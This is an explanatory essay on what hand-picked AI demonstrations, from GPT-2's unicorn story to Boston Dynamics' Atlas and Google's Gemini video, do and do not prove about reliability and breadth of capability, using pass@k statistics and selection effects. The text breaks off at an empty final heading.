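# What Showcase Demonstrations Establish About the Breadth of AI Capabilities in Language, Games and Physical Tasks

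## Showcase demonstrations and the claims drawn from them

A showcase demonstration is an example of an AI system succeeding that someone chose or arranged to show the public. Many people first meet a new system this way. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) introduced GPT-2, a language model (a program that writes by predicting the next word of a text), with a few hand-picked samples of its writing. One of them, a news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, became famous. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the company DeepMind, beat the Go master Lee Sedol by four games to one. DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, reported the match game by game in *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* (2016). In November 2026 the robot maker Boston Dynamics released a video of its humanoid Atlas, on wheels instead of feet, jumping, spinning through a full circle and landing.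 The Korea Times' *Boston Dynamics' Atlas robot pulls off 360-degree spinning jump on wheels* (2026) likened the move to figure skating.

Hardly anyone disputes that these demonstrations happened. People disagree about what they imply, and much of that disagreement comes from treating three claims of very different strength as one.

### Existence, rate and range

The most modest conclusion from Atlas's jump is an existence claim, meaning that the system can do the task at least once, under some conditions. If the footage is genuine, it proves that Atlas landed a full spin on wheels, on that floor, after that training. Later falls would not refute this.

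A rate claim gives the share of attempts that succeed. Atlas might land the spin nine times in ten, or only three. The Korea Times reports that it landed the jump on the first attempt. That is more information than most videos provide, but a robot that lands half its jumps will land the first one half the time. The rate also depends on what counts as an attempt. The engineers had trained Atlas by reinforcement learning, in which a machine tries, gets feedback and adjusts, and had worked to transfer the results from computer simulation to the real robot, so the first attempt on hardware may have followed a great many in simulation.

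A range claim covers a whole class of tasks or settings, including ones that nobody showed. It can be fairly narrow (Atlas could do the same spin on wet concrete, or with a box in its arms) or very broad (robots now have the body control for physical work in general). Boston Dynamics does not make the very broad claim. It calls the wheeled Atlas a research platform and has no plans to sell it. Its parent company, Hyundai, plans to put Atlas to work at a plant in Georgia in 2028, starting with classifying and sequencing parts, according to *Boston Dynamics' Atlas robot moves more like a gymnast than machine* (Ko, 2026). A spinning jump is little evidence of whether a robot can pick the right part out of a bin.

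A claim about the range of a machine's abilities is useful only if it includes success rates for the tasks it covers. Without them, "Atlas can do acrobatics" means only that the robot has performed certain acrobatic moves at least once. A high success rate does not establish range either, since a machine could land one jump every time and be unable to do anything else.

An episode from October 2026 shows how easily one of the three claims can hold while another fails. The Chinese company Unitree released a video in which its new humanoid, the H2-X, jumps from a platform about four metres high and performs a flip. Within days, the robot failed a side flip and lost part of a leg at a live event in Hangzhou (Global Times, *Unitree's newly unveiled humanoid robot stumbles at demo*, 2026). The accident weakens the range claim, the natural inference that a robot able to do the first flip can do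 acrobatics generally, including in front of a crowd. It does not affect the existence claim about the first flip. Strictly speaking, it is also not evidence about that flip's success rate, because a side flip is a different move.

### Capability, breadth and reliability

The word "capability" is ambiguous between these claims. It ordinarily means something a system can do, and "can" might mean that the system has done it once or that it does it reliably. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, argue for the more demanding sense, in which, roughly, a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed were it to "try". They illustrate the need for reliability with an imaginary model, UNIFORM, which ignores its input and picks every next fragment of text at random. UNIFORM has some tiny chance of writing anything that a good language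 model writes. If one possible success were enough, UNIFORM would be capable of everything that a language model can do.

Other researchers use the word more loosely. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) separates accuracy, the chance of a correct answer in a single attempt, from capability, which requires only that the model can produce a correct answer with a probability above a small threshold, typically between one in a thousand and one in a hundred. A model that solves a problem once in fifty attempts therefore has the capability in this sense, but not in Harding and Sharadin's.

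If a system has probability p of succeeding in one attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in k independent attempts, which researchers call pass@k, is 1 − (1 − p)^k. When p is 10%, ten attempts produce at least one success about 65% of the time. With enough attempts, an unreliable system can easily produce the one success that an existence claim requires.

Breadth, the range of different tasks a system can do, is also separate from reliability, which is how dependably it does a given task when someone repeats it or changes the conditions slightly. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) illustrates the difference with an invented model that attempts ten tasks four times each. At first it solves nine of them every time and the tenth never. It might then get worse by losing three tasks entirely while still solving the other six every time, or by solving each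 of the nine on some attempts but none of them on all four. One overall success rate can hide which of these happened, because 24 successes in 40 attempts could be six tasks solved four times each or nine tasks solved two or three times each. In the first case, a user who knows which six tasks the model solves can rely on it for those, but in the second, the user has to check its work every time.

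Measuring the breadth of an AI system's capabilities takes more than an example. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. A held-out task is a test task that the developers have not seen and that is absent from the training data. Harding and Sharadin illustrate the need for such tasks with a man called Kevin, who sorts genuine Ming vases from forgeries without a mistake. Kevin may have seen all of these vases before, with their labels, and remembered them, in which case his perfect score would be no evidence that he can spot a forgery.

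The terms "harness" and "teleoperation" help identify who or what deserves credit for a success. A language model on its own only turns text into scores for possible next fragments of text. The harness is the software around it that feeds it inputs, keeps its memory and carries out its actions. Harding and Sharadin treat such software as part of the background conditions of a test, like the lighting in a room where someone inspects vases, though they add that a sufficiently elaborate harness in effect makes a new model. Either way, a demonstration is evidence about a model in a particular harness, and the same model may do better or worse in another. For robots, a similar issue arises with teleoperation, the control of a robot by a human at a distance. If a teleoperated robot folds a shirt, the robot has good hands and motors, but the operator decided where to fold.

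### Why people argue from examples

Examples are vivid and take almost no effort to understand. OpenAI's GPT-2 announcement included both text samples and a table of benchmark results. But when *Innocent unicorns considered harmful?* (Keydana and Luraschi, 2019) looked back in October 2019 at why the model had caused such a stir, it listed the stunning samples first. Anyone can judge a sample story about unicorns, whereas few readers know what a perplexity of 8.6 on the LAMBADA test means.

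Examples are also available before systematic tests, and they are often the only evidence there is. OpenAI at first kept the full GPT-2 to itself, so outsiders could not run their own tests on it. Many uses never get a systematic test. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, ask which benchmark a business owner should consult before letting a model answer client emails, and point out that nobody can build a new benchmark for every possible task. Harding and Sharadin add that most capabilities have no benchmark, and that some, such as writing beautiful poetry or organising one particular person's calendar, may never get a good one.

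Vafa and his co-authors ran a large survey to test how well people infer what else a language model can do from one of its answers. Each respondent guessed how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and could then revise the guess. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 tasks. Respondents were selective about when they revised. They kept their original guess for most randomly paired questions, and a fairly simple program could learn to predict which pairs would change it.

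The program also predicted that a wrong answer would change people's minds more often than a right one, with an average probability of 0.46 compared with 0.32. This pattern comes from exam questions, and nobody in the survey was watching a public demonstration. If it also holds for demonstrations, showcases mostly leave out the evidence their audiences would respond to most, because they contain few wrong answers.

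Vafa and colleagues next compared these predicted beliefs with what eight language models could do. GPT-4, the most capable of the eight, matched expectations best for a user willing to rely on a model whenever success seemed more likely than not. It matched them worst for a user who needed to be 99% sure, because people who had seen it succeed became too confident about where else it would succeed. The margin at the 99% threshold is small (GPT-4 scored 0.379, against 0.392 for the best model) and the models are now old, so the ranking deserves little weight. The individual failures are more instructive. Llama-2, a model from Meta, worked out a quantity in economics and then got plain arithmetic wrong. It also tracked one player's position through a series of swaps in a soccer match but lost track of another player in a nearly identical problem.

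Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) argue in *Human Learning about AI Performance* that people judge AI by the model of ability they use for other people, a habit they call performance anthropomorphism, and so take success at something humans find hard as strong evidence of good performance overall. This inference works well for humans, since a person who can do a backflip can certainly climb stairs, and a person who can do university economics can add. It works for a machine only if tasks come in roughly the same order of difficulty for the machine as for us, and a demonstration doesn't show whether they do.

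### The argument from a series of showcases

*Visualizing the deep learning revolution*, a May 2023 essay by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, makes a stronger kind of case than a single example can by comparing many examples over time. Ngo argues for three theses. The first is that AI systems have advanced so far on so many kinds of task that it has become difficult to name one they can't do. The second is that these advances came mainly from scaling up simple algorithms, with modern systems using millions of times more computing power than those of a decade before, and much less from deeper theoretical understanding. The third is that most experts failed to foresee the pace of progress, and that those who did foresee it often also warn of existential risk from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with something like the full range of human abilities.

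His evidence comes from four domains. In vision, systems went from generating basic shapes to generating photorealistic images and video. In games, they progressed from playing simple Atari games to playing strategy games that require long-term planning. Language models learned to reason and write code, and in science, AI produced breakthroughs in protein folding and mathematical proof.

A series of dated showcases can provide evidence of progress that no single showcase can. Selection may explain why a given picture looks good, but it does not easily explain why the best picture of one year looks so much better than the best of five years earlier, since people were selecting the best ones then too. Unless selection has become much stricter, the comparison is fair, and the progress in what AI can do at its best is real. Only the first thesis rests on this evidence. The second is about causes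 and needs records of computing power and algorithms, and the third is about the track record of forecasters.

Even the first thesis has a problem with breadth, because a series of demonstrations drawn from many systems shows the breadth of a field even if each system is narrow. The program that played Go, for example, did not predict protein structures. Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, similarly describes one success leading to the next, from Go to protein structures to mathematics, and grants that his company's scientific models are "highly specialized". His examples also show the gap between the breadth of the field and that of a single system narrowing. AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, two systems built for mathematics, reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. An advanced version of Gemini, the company's general-purpose model, reached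 gold-medal standard at the 2025 olympiad. The objection is therefore weaker now than when Ngo wrote, at least for work done on a screen.

Second Thoughts' *If AGI Means Everything People Do... What is it That People Do?* raises another difficulty, which has aged less. It argues that nobody in AI has described the breadth of what people do, let alone measured it, and that tests cover whatever is easy to measure. If that is right, it is hard to name a task beyond AI partly because the tasks that come to mind are the ones with names and scores, and a great deal of ordinary work has neither.

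Robotics is not among Ngo's four domains. In all four, a system takes in data and puts out data, so an attempt uses few resources and a failure breaks nothing, whereas the H2-X lost part of a leg doing its side flip. Even if everything the essay says about images, games, language and science is right, it gives no grounds for a conclusion about robots in kitchens or factories. Hassabis holds that an AI must understand the physical world before it counts as truly general. *Case Studies in Public & Private Policy Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, a course casebook, assigns Ngo's essay and asks readers to extrapolate the improvements a few more years, which also leads to a claim about the range of AI capabilities, but for systems that do not exist yet.

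### Where selection enters

Somebody makes a string of choices before a demonstration reaches the public, and selection can enter at any of four stages.

Selection can enter a demonstration through the task, the setting, the attempts shown and the editing. Boston Dynamics picked movements that would strain Atlas's motors and control system. The setting includes the room, the props, the wording of a prompt, the harness and any teleoperation. GPT-2's unicorn story, for example, continued from two sentences written by a person. Demonstrators also choose which attempts the public sees, and OpenAI admitted in a footnote that it had chosen its GPT-2 samples by hand. Editing adds further choices about cuts, playback speed and what to leave out of the frame. When Boston Dynamics released a video of Atlas doing a cartwheel and a back tumble in February 2026, Ko noted that the company had left in some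 of the robot's falls, which it could easily have cut.

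## What a selected success can and cannot prove

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the probability of at least one success in k attempts, called pass@k, is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The term (1 − p)^k is the probability that every attempt fails. Suppose a robot attempting a flip has a 10% chance of landing it and a 90% chance of falling. The probability that it falls ten times in a row is 0.9^10, or about 35%. A company that films ten attempts and publishes the best one will therefore have a video of a successful flip about 65% of the time.

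### Hidden attempts

Viewers see the success but usually don't learn k, the number of attempts. A robot with almost any success rate p can produce the same clip if k is large enough. To have a 95% chance of at least one success, a robot with a success rate of 50% needs five attempts, one at 10% needs 29, one at 1% needs 299, and one at 0.1% needs 2,995.

If one robot lands 90% of its flips and another lands 1%, a success on a single attempt is 90 times as likely from the better robot, so it is strong evidence about which robot is on screen. If each robot gets 300 attempts, the better one is practically certain to land at least one flip and the worse one has a 95% chance, so a clip of a success barely helps to tell them apart. A viewer who doesn't know the number of attempts, k, can conclude little more than that the success rate, p, is above zero.

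Disclosing the number of attempts, k, helps only a little if the demonstrator withholds the number of successes. "Our best of ten" is compatible with a success rate as low as 0.5%, since ten attempts at that rate would produce at least one success about one time in twenty. For "our best of 100", the rate could be as low as 0.05%. Reporting "three out of ten" would take no more space and be far more informative.

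Selection can also happen without anyone hiding anything. If twenty laboratories make one attempt each and only those that succeed release a video, k is effectively twenty for the public, even though each laboratory is honest about its single attempt. Something similar happens when a company tries its robot on fifty chores and shows the one that went well.

### What a few unselected runs establish

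This problem goes away if the demonstrator commits in advance to publishing the result, whatever it is. Even then, a few runs establish less about a system's success rate than one might expect. Statisticians quantify this with a 95% lower bound, which is the success rate at which a record this good would occur one time in twenty. A system with a lower success rate would do this well even less often.

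If a system succeeds in all of its n attempts, the lower bound on its success rate p is given by p^n = 0.05. One success in one attempt gives a bound of 5%. Twenty successes in twenty attempts give a bound of about 86%, the twentieth root of 0.05. The same reasoning gives an upper bound for a system that fails every time.

| Attempts | If all succeed, p is at least | If all fail, p is at most |
|---|---|---|
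| 1 | 5% | 95% |
| 5 | 55% | 45% |
| 10 | 74% | 26% |
| 20 | 86% | 14% |
| 59 | 95% | 5% |
| 299 | 99% | 1% |

Atlas reportedly landed its spinning jump on the first attempt, which puts the jump in the top row, but only if we would also have heard about a fall. A factory that can tolerate one failure in a hundred needs to see 299 successes in a row to be assured of that reliability. One failure in 20 attempts lowers the bound from 86% to 78%.

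Many evaluators estimate the uncertainty of an observed success rate p over n runs as √(p(1 − p)/n), which is zero when every run succeeds or every run fails. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, point out that such a record does not establish that the true probability is one or zero. Reporting 100% with no uncertainty after five successful runs is therefore a mistake, since the true rate could be as low as 55%.

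### At least once, or every time

Pass@k rises as k grows, because every extra attempt is another chance to succeed. Researchers who care about dependable systems also use pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the probability that all k attempts succeed. This equals p^k, so it falls as k grows. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k for AI agents that handle customer service for an imaginary shop and airline. The paper associates pass@k with discovering solutions and pass^k with reliability.

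The right measure depends on whether anyone can easily check the results. If a programmer has automatic tests that pick out the one working program in ten, pass@10 describes what the programmer will get. An airline passenger has one conversation and no such test, so the airline should care about pass^k over thousands of passengers. A showcase demonstration is closest to pass@k, except that k is unknown and the demonstrator does the checking.

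Since nobody knows p exactly, evaluators have to estimate both measures from n recorded runs, of which c succeeded. Simply using c/n in place of p gives a biased answer. The better method is to look at every possible group of k runs among the n and count how many qualify. The estimates are then

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k) and pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. If five of ten runs succeed, for example, there are 45 possible pairs of runs. Ten pairs contain two successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 22%, whereas squaring 50% would give 25%. Another 25 pairs contain one success, so pass@2 comes to 78%, against 75% from the simple method. The shortcut thus overstates reliability, as Milletarì and Kundu show, and understates the chance of at least one success, as *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) explains.

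Both estimates also assume that earlier attempts leave the outside world unchanged for later ones, a condition that *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) states explicitly. If an agent cancels the wrong booking or a robot breaks an egg on the first attempt, the second attempt starts from different conditions unless someone resets them.

Two systems with the same average can have very different pass^k. Suppose system A always succeeds at half of its tasks and succeeds at the other half 50% of the time, while system B succeeds at every task 75% of the time, so both average 75%. For A, pass^4 is the average of 1 and 0.5^4, or 53%. For B it is 0.75^4, or 32%. Over 20 attempts, pass^k is still 50% for A but falls to 0.3% for B. Pass@4 reverses the order, since B solves 99.6% of its tasks at least once in four attempts and A solves 97%. B would therefore produce slightly more successes to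 select for a demonstration, even though A would be much more reliable in repeated use.

Real systems can have gaps this wide. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) found that the language model Qwen3.8-27B completed 89% of a set of business tasks at least once in 20 attempts and 11% of them in all 20.

### From one task to a class of tasks

A range claim needs a defined class of tasks and a sample from it. Suppose a robot attempts 20 chores drawn at random from a list of 1,000, each once, and succeeds every time. The 86% bound then applies to its average success rate across the whole list, including the 980 chores it didn't attempt. If the robot's maker picks the 20 chores, the bound no longer holds, because those might be the only ones the robot can do. Without a list, no sample can represent "household chores", because people will disagree about whether the phrase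 includes tasks like ironing a shirt or unblocking a drain.

The mix of tasks matters as much as the number. Milletarì and Kundu give the example of an agent that succeeds 20% of the time on one task and 80% of the time on another. If the first task makes up three quarters of the work, the agent's overall success rate is 35%. With the proportions reversed, it is 65%. A demonstrator who controls the mix can get either rate while reporting every run honestly, and repeating the runs will not correct for the choice of mix.

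Repeating tasks is also a poor substitute for testing new ones. In a simulation of 20 tasks with 20 attempts at each, the average success rate was 48%. Treating the 400 attempts as 400 separate tasks gave a standard error, a measure of uncertainty, of 2.5 percentage points. The correct standard error for performance on the wider class of tasks was 7.3 points, because the simulation included only 20 different tasks.

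### Why skills that go together in people can come apart in machines

People usually judge one another's abilities without a random sample of tasks, and this mostly works. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, explains why. People who do well on one test of mental ability tend to do well on others, a pattern that psychologists summarise as a general factor, g. Chess shows how this happens. Nobody is born knowing how to play, so a strong player must have learned the game using general abilities that could also have been used to learn many other things. We can infer the general ability from the particular skill because humans have no other way to acquire that skill.

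Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, argues that developers can "buy" skill at a known task with built-in knowledge or training data. His main example of built-in knowledge is Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Neither the program nor what its makers learned from building it applied to anything except similar board games. His example of training data is OpenAI Five, which trained on 45,000 years' worth of play at the video game Dota 2 and beat top human players. It could play only a restricted version of the game, with 16 of more than 100 characters, and ordinary players found reliable ways to beat it within days of getting access.

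Chollet also describes an extreme case, a program that plays from a large table of game situations, each listed with a good action. In a new situation, the program finds the most similar entry and copies its action. With unlimited data to fill the table, it could master any video game, although it has almost no ability to deal with anything unfamiliar. High skill at a game is therefore not enough to tell this program from a system that could quickly learn a different game. Chollet proposes to measure intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, taking into account the knowledge it started with, the experience it needed and how different the new tasks are from the old. He designed the ARC puzzles with this measure in mind.

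Chollet's argument against inferring breadth from one skill is convincing, but it does not show that a system trained or programmed for particular tasks is narrow. If developers have trained or programmed a system to do ten thousand tasks, it can do ten thousand tasks, and a customer who needs only those may not care how it learned them. Chollet's comparison of deep learning systems to a lookup table was also about the systems of 2019, which were much less general than today's. He accepted that later methods might generalise better, and insisted only that high skill at a known task could not prove it.

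Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and former director of MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, has made a similar complaint for years, that people confuse performance with competence. By performance he means success at a specific task, and by competence the wider ability we would expect of a person who succeeded at it. He included this confusion in a list of mistakes about AI's future in a 2017 essay, which Wladawsky-Berger (2025) summarises. His example in *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise* (Brooks, 2015) is a program that correctly labels a photograph as a baby with a stuffed toy. A person who can do that can also see where the baby is and where to hold its bottle. The image programs of 2014 could not give a robot either piece of information.

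Brooks (2026) applies the distinction in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* to robots that dance and somersault, which he calls "humanoid robot theater". He writes that these robots have practised their routines for exactly the floors and walls in the video, whereas a four-year-old can walk into a strange house and open a door with a kind of handle she has never seen. He adds that nobody had yet shown a robot doing all of a delivery driver's job from the van to an unfamiliar front door, even in a laboratory.

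That last observation is better evidence than it may seem. Robot companies have strong incentives to film such a delivery, can retake it as often as they like, and need only one success. Until someone releases such a video, its absence probably means that the success rate is very low or that the companies have not seriously tried.

### What a success is evidence of

Brooks uses "competence" to mean range, whereas psychologists and linguists generally use it for something that underlies behaviour. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020), competence is what a system knows, and performance is what it does when someone prompts it to use that knowledge. Good performance can occur without competence, and vice versa. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) gives the examples of a student who passes a test by cheating and a student who knows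 the material but fails from anxiety.

How strongly a success supports a claim of competence depends on how often systems without that competence succeed and how often systems with it fail. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that evaluators always make assumptions about such things, usually without saying so, and should instead start from an explicit theory of capability. On their account, a test score is evidence from which evaluators infer capability, not a direct measurement of it, and the inference needs a model of how ability produces answers.

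The simplest model, which most AI benchmarks rely on implicitly, treats a score as true ability plus random error, so averaging over many questions cancels the error. Item response theory, which underlies many adaptive exams for people, estimates the test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty, and so gives more credit for success on hard questions. A third family of models divides capability into separate skills and allows for slips, in which someone with all the required skills still fails, and guesses, in which someone without them succeeds.

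One unselected success multiplies the odds that the system has the skill by (1 − s)/g, where s is the probability of a slip (failing despite having the skill) and g is the probability of a lucky guess (succeeding without it). On a four-option question with a 10% slip rate, this factor is 0.9/0.25, or 3.6, which is modest evidence. With the same slip rate and a one-in-a-thousand chance of lucky success, the factor is 900.

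Jo and Wilson object to the simplest model mainly because AI errors are often not random. Changing the wording of a question, the model's settings or the preceding conversation can systematically raise or lower scores. A typical benchmark has one wording per question, often from the same few writers, so adding questions in the same style need not cancel the effect. A demonstration may have only one wording, which the demonstrator can keep adjusting until it works.

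Jo and Wilson tested seven fairly small open models on eight tasks, with several wordings of each question, to see how much the choice of theory matters. Averages and item response theory mostly ranked the models in the same order, but conclusions about particular abilities varied more. One model was equally accurate on a task about word categories and a task about sarcasm, but item response theory assigned it less ability on the sarcasm task, where the questions were easier. Estimates of social reasoning rose markedly when the researchers added world knowledge as a separate skill, because mistakes could then be attributed to a lack of knowledge rather than poor social reasoning. The choice of theory therefore matters a great deal for judging what a model is good at, though it may matter little for deciding which model is better.

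Jo and Wilson consider the objections that engineers may want a quick, simple score to tell them whether a change helped, and that practical users may care only whether a score predicts real-world results. They accept both uses but reply that even a rough score depends on assumptions about what counts as noise, and that these assumptions cause trouble once people reuse the score to make claims about general progress. That seems right, and such reuse is common. A showcase needs at least as much explanation as a score, but few video captions cover everything that Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) say an evaluator should specify in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*. Their list includes the task, the prompting technique, and the system's version, settings, tools and computing budget.

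### The case for taking one success seriously

A selected demonstration can still disprove a claim that AI cannot do a certain thing. One genuine success is enough, however many failures came before it. People have made many such claims, often saying that a task was impossible for AI in principle, and those claims are false even if the AI succeeds only rarely.

Selection also cannot explain every success, because demonstrators can only select from what a system produces. A random guesser gets one four-option question right a quarter of the time, but gets a hundred in a row right only about once in 10^60 attempts, which is more than any company can run. When a task requires a long chain of correct steps and the answer is not in the training data, a single success, even the best of a million attempts, is very strong evidence that the system has some relevant ability, though it may use that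 ability unreliably.

Failures are often weaker evidence than they look. One failure in one attempt is compatible with a success rate of up to 95%. Even a long run of failures supports a conclusion only about the setup that produced them, since all of the attempts may share a bad prompt or an unsuitable harness. Researchers call the work of drawing out what a model can do elicitation, and when it is done poorly, capable systems often fail. If a capable system fails 60% of the time and an incapable one succeeds by luck once in a thousand attempts, a success multiplies the odds that the system is capable by 400, while a failure reduces them by only about 40%.

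Poor performance can hide competence, as Firestone illustrates with research on infants. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object floating in mid-air than at one resting on a surface, which suggests that they expect things to fall and drop toys because their hands are clumsy. Similarly, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes how a language model can fail a test of reasoning about false beliefs because it does not answer in the required format, even though the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers show the relevant competence. Giving a subject a better way to respond does not always reveal more ability. Researchers who suspected that chimpanzees lacked only the vocal tract for speech raised one, Nim Chimpsky, with sign language, but he never mastered its grammar.

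An occasional success may also become a frequent one. Milletarì and Kundu compared Qwen3.8-27B before and after additional reinforcement learning. Its average success rate rose by between 4 and 15 percentage points across five kinds of business work, while the share of tasks it could solve at least once in 20 attempts hardly changed. The training seems mostly to have made the model better at tasks it could already solve sometimes. The comparison covers one model on one benchmark, and the researchers caution that pass@k, the rate of solving a task at least once in k attempts, neither predicts nor limits what a model can do after training. Still, tasks that a system now completes once in twenty attempts are a reasonable place to look for improvement.

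These considerations matter most when a test is meant to give early warning of danger. Carro and colleagues note that evaluators also test models to find emerging and dangerous capabilities and to predict whether future models could cause catastrophic harm. For that purpose, an ordinary user's average result is the wrong measure, because an attacker can choose the best prompt, try again after every failure and stop at the first success. If a model can write a working cyberattack in 1% of attempts, an attacker who can make 300 attempts and test each result has a 95% chance of getting one. Evaluators who want to rule this out need an upper bound on what anyone could get from the model, and a short series of failures does not provide it. Even if all 20 of their attempts fail, the success rate could be as high as 14%, which would give an attacker a 95% chance of at least one success in 20 more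 attempts.

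## Text samples, staged conversations and machine-checked proofs

### GPT-2 and the ten tries

OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2 in February 2019 is a good model of how to publish selected text, because the company told readers a fair amount about the selection. It labelled each sample with the number of tries it took, such as ten for the unicorn story and 25 for a mock essay against recycling. OpenAI called its hand-picking "meta-cherry-picking" and added that it thought the samples "not too unrepresentative". The "meta" is apt because staff chose an output for each prompt and then chose which prompts to show, and the number of tries covers only the first choice.

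Even that number is ambiguous. GPT-2's success rate was about one in ten if staff stopped at the first acceptable unicorn story, but it may have been higher if they generated ten and kept the best, since several of the others may also have been acceptable.

OpenAI also estimated that GPT-2 wrote reasonable samples about 50% of the time on topics that were common in the training data, such as Brexit, Miley Cyrus or *The Lord of the Rings*. On technical or obscure subjects, the model could do badly. The 50% figure is only a rough impression, because OpenAI did not define "reasonable" or give the number of samples behind the estimate. But the company did warn readers that typical output was worse than what they had just read. It also listed characteristic failures, including repetition, abrupt changes of subject and occasional descriptions of fires burning under water.

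The accompanying technical paper, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford and colleagues, 2019), prints side by side the unselected continuations that GPT-2 and a much smaller model wrote for randomly chosen web articles. Radford and colleagues also note that GPT-2's writing was generally worse on unusual prompts like the unicorn one. In May 2019 OpenAI released about 250,000 outputs for each model size and setting, so anyone could draw a hundred at random and work out a success rate by their own standard.

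### GPT-3: a test on readers, and a test by critics

A year later OpenAI replaced the showcase story with an experiment. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, Brown and colleagues gave the model the titles and subtitles of 25 articles from a news website and had it write an article for each. The real articles were not in the training data. A program formatted and selected the outputs so that no person could pick the good ones. About 80 people in the United States then read a mix of real and generated articles of around 200 words and judged whether a person or a model had written each.

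Readers were right 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. To check that readers were paying attention, the researchers ran the same test with a deliberately bad model, and readers were right 86% of the time. A second test with longer articles, averaging 569 words, gave 52% again.

How human GPT-3's writing appears depends heavily on how the sample articles are chosen. Readers correctly identified its most convincing article, about a split in the United Methodist Church, only 12% of the time, and its least convincing one 61% of the time. If OpenAI had published only the Methodist story and its score, GPT-3's articles would have seemed more human than those of human journalists. The average across articles supports the more modest claim that readers could barely tell GPT-3's short news articles from real ones. It does not establish that the articles were true, because nobody asked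 the readers to judge that.

Critics select examples too. In August 2020 the psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis published *GPT-3, Bloviator*, an essay built around a handful of the model's mistakes. In the best-known example, the prompt describes a thirsty person with a cold who absent-mindedly adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice, and GPT-3 continued the story by having the person drink it and die. OpenAI had not given Marcus and Davis access to the model, so a colleague who did have access ran their questions.

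Marcus and Davis later put all 157 of their trials online, counting 71 as successes, 70 as failures and 16 as flawed. GPT-3 had succeeded about as often as it had failed, though a reader of the essay alone could easily have thought that it nearly always failed at such questions. The 45% success rate is not an estimate for ordinary use, since they had written the questions to expose weaknesses.

The mistakes did support part of Marcus and Davis's case. One failure is enough to refute the claim that a machine can always do something, and GPT-3's admirers sometimes wrote as if it understood everyday situations as people do. Marcus and Davis also argued that users could not know in advance which wording would get a sensible answer. Their full list is better evidence for this than the essay because it includes the successes.

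### GPT-4 and informal exploration

*Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), by Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, returned to examples on a much larger scale. The researchers had early access to GPT-4 and worried that it had already seen the standard benchmarks in training, so they took an approach closer to psychology, inventing unusual tasks and following up on the answers. They asked for a rhyming proof that there are infinitely many primes, and for a stable way to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. They also asked GPT-4 to draw a unicorn by writing code in TikZ, a language for technical diagrams. To check whether it understood its own drawing, they removed the horn from the code, disguised the rest, and asked the model to put the horn back, which it did in the right place.

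Bubeck and colleagues concluded from many such examples that GPT-4 could reasonably be viewed as an early, incomplete version of an artificial general intelligence, which is a very broad claim about its range. They admitted that their method was subjective and informal and might not meet the standards of scientific evaluation. Maarten Sap, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, cited this admission when he told *The New York Times* that companies were using the format of a research paper for publicity. Marcus objected that outsiders had neither the model nor a description of its training data, so they could not repeat the tests or rule out that the data contained something similar. OpenAI trained the model further before releasing it, so even paying customers were using a different version.

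The method was better suited to showing that a capability existed. An invented task with follow-up questions is harder to pass from memory than an old exam question, and GPT-4 passed a great variety of them. But Bubeck and colleagues rarely report how many prompts they tried and left out. Where they did count, the results were less flattering. On one-digit sums such as 7 × 4 + 8 × 8, GPT-4 was right 58% of the time when it answered directly. When it wrote out the intermediate steps, it made no mistakes, even with numbers up to 40. A demonstrator could therefore have made the same model seem able or unable to do arithmetic by choosing how it answered.

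### A conversation that did not take place

In December 2023 Google introduced its Gemini model with a six-minute video, *Hands-on with Gemini*. In it, a person draws a duck, hides a ball under a cup and makes hand gestures, and a voice comments on each immediately, as though Gemini were watching and listening.

Google's staff had given Gemini still images from the footage with written prompts. The company confirmed this to Bloomberg the day after the launch, and it had published many of the real prompts in a companion post for developers, *How it's Made*. In the video, the person silently makes the gestures for rock, paper and scissors, and Gemini names the game. In the real prompt, staff showed Gemini pictures of all three gestures together, asked what the person was doing, and hinted that it was a game. In another scene, the person lines up drawings of the sun, a duck and Saturn and asks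 whether the order is right. The written prompt also included an instruction to consider the distance from the sun.

In the video's description, Google said it had reduced the delays and shortened the answers, but it did not mention the still images or the typed prompts. Oriol Vinyals, one of Gemini's leaders, replied to critics that all the prompts and outputs were real and that the video illustrated what such products could look like.

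A hand-picked sample still shows that a model can produce such output, since the model did write the unicorn story. Google, however, edited its video to suggest a live spoken conversation about moving images that had not taken place. Gemini had actually recognised rock, paper, scissors from three pictures and a hint. The video therefore provided no evidence of the ability that most impressed viewers, although live systems of this kind arrived the following year and showed that the idea was realistic.

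### Selective scores

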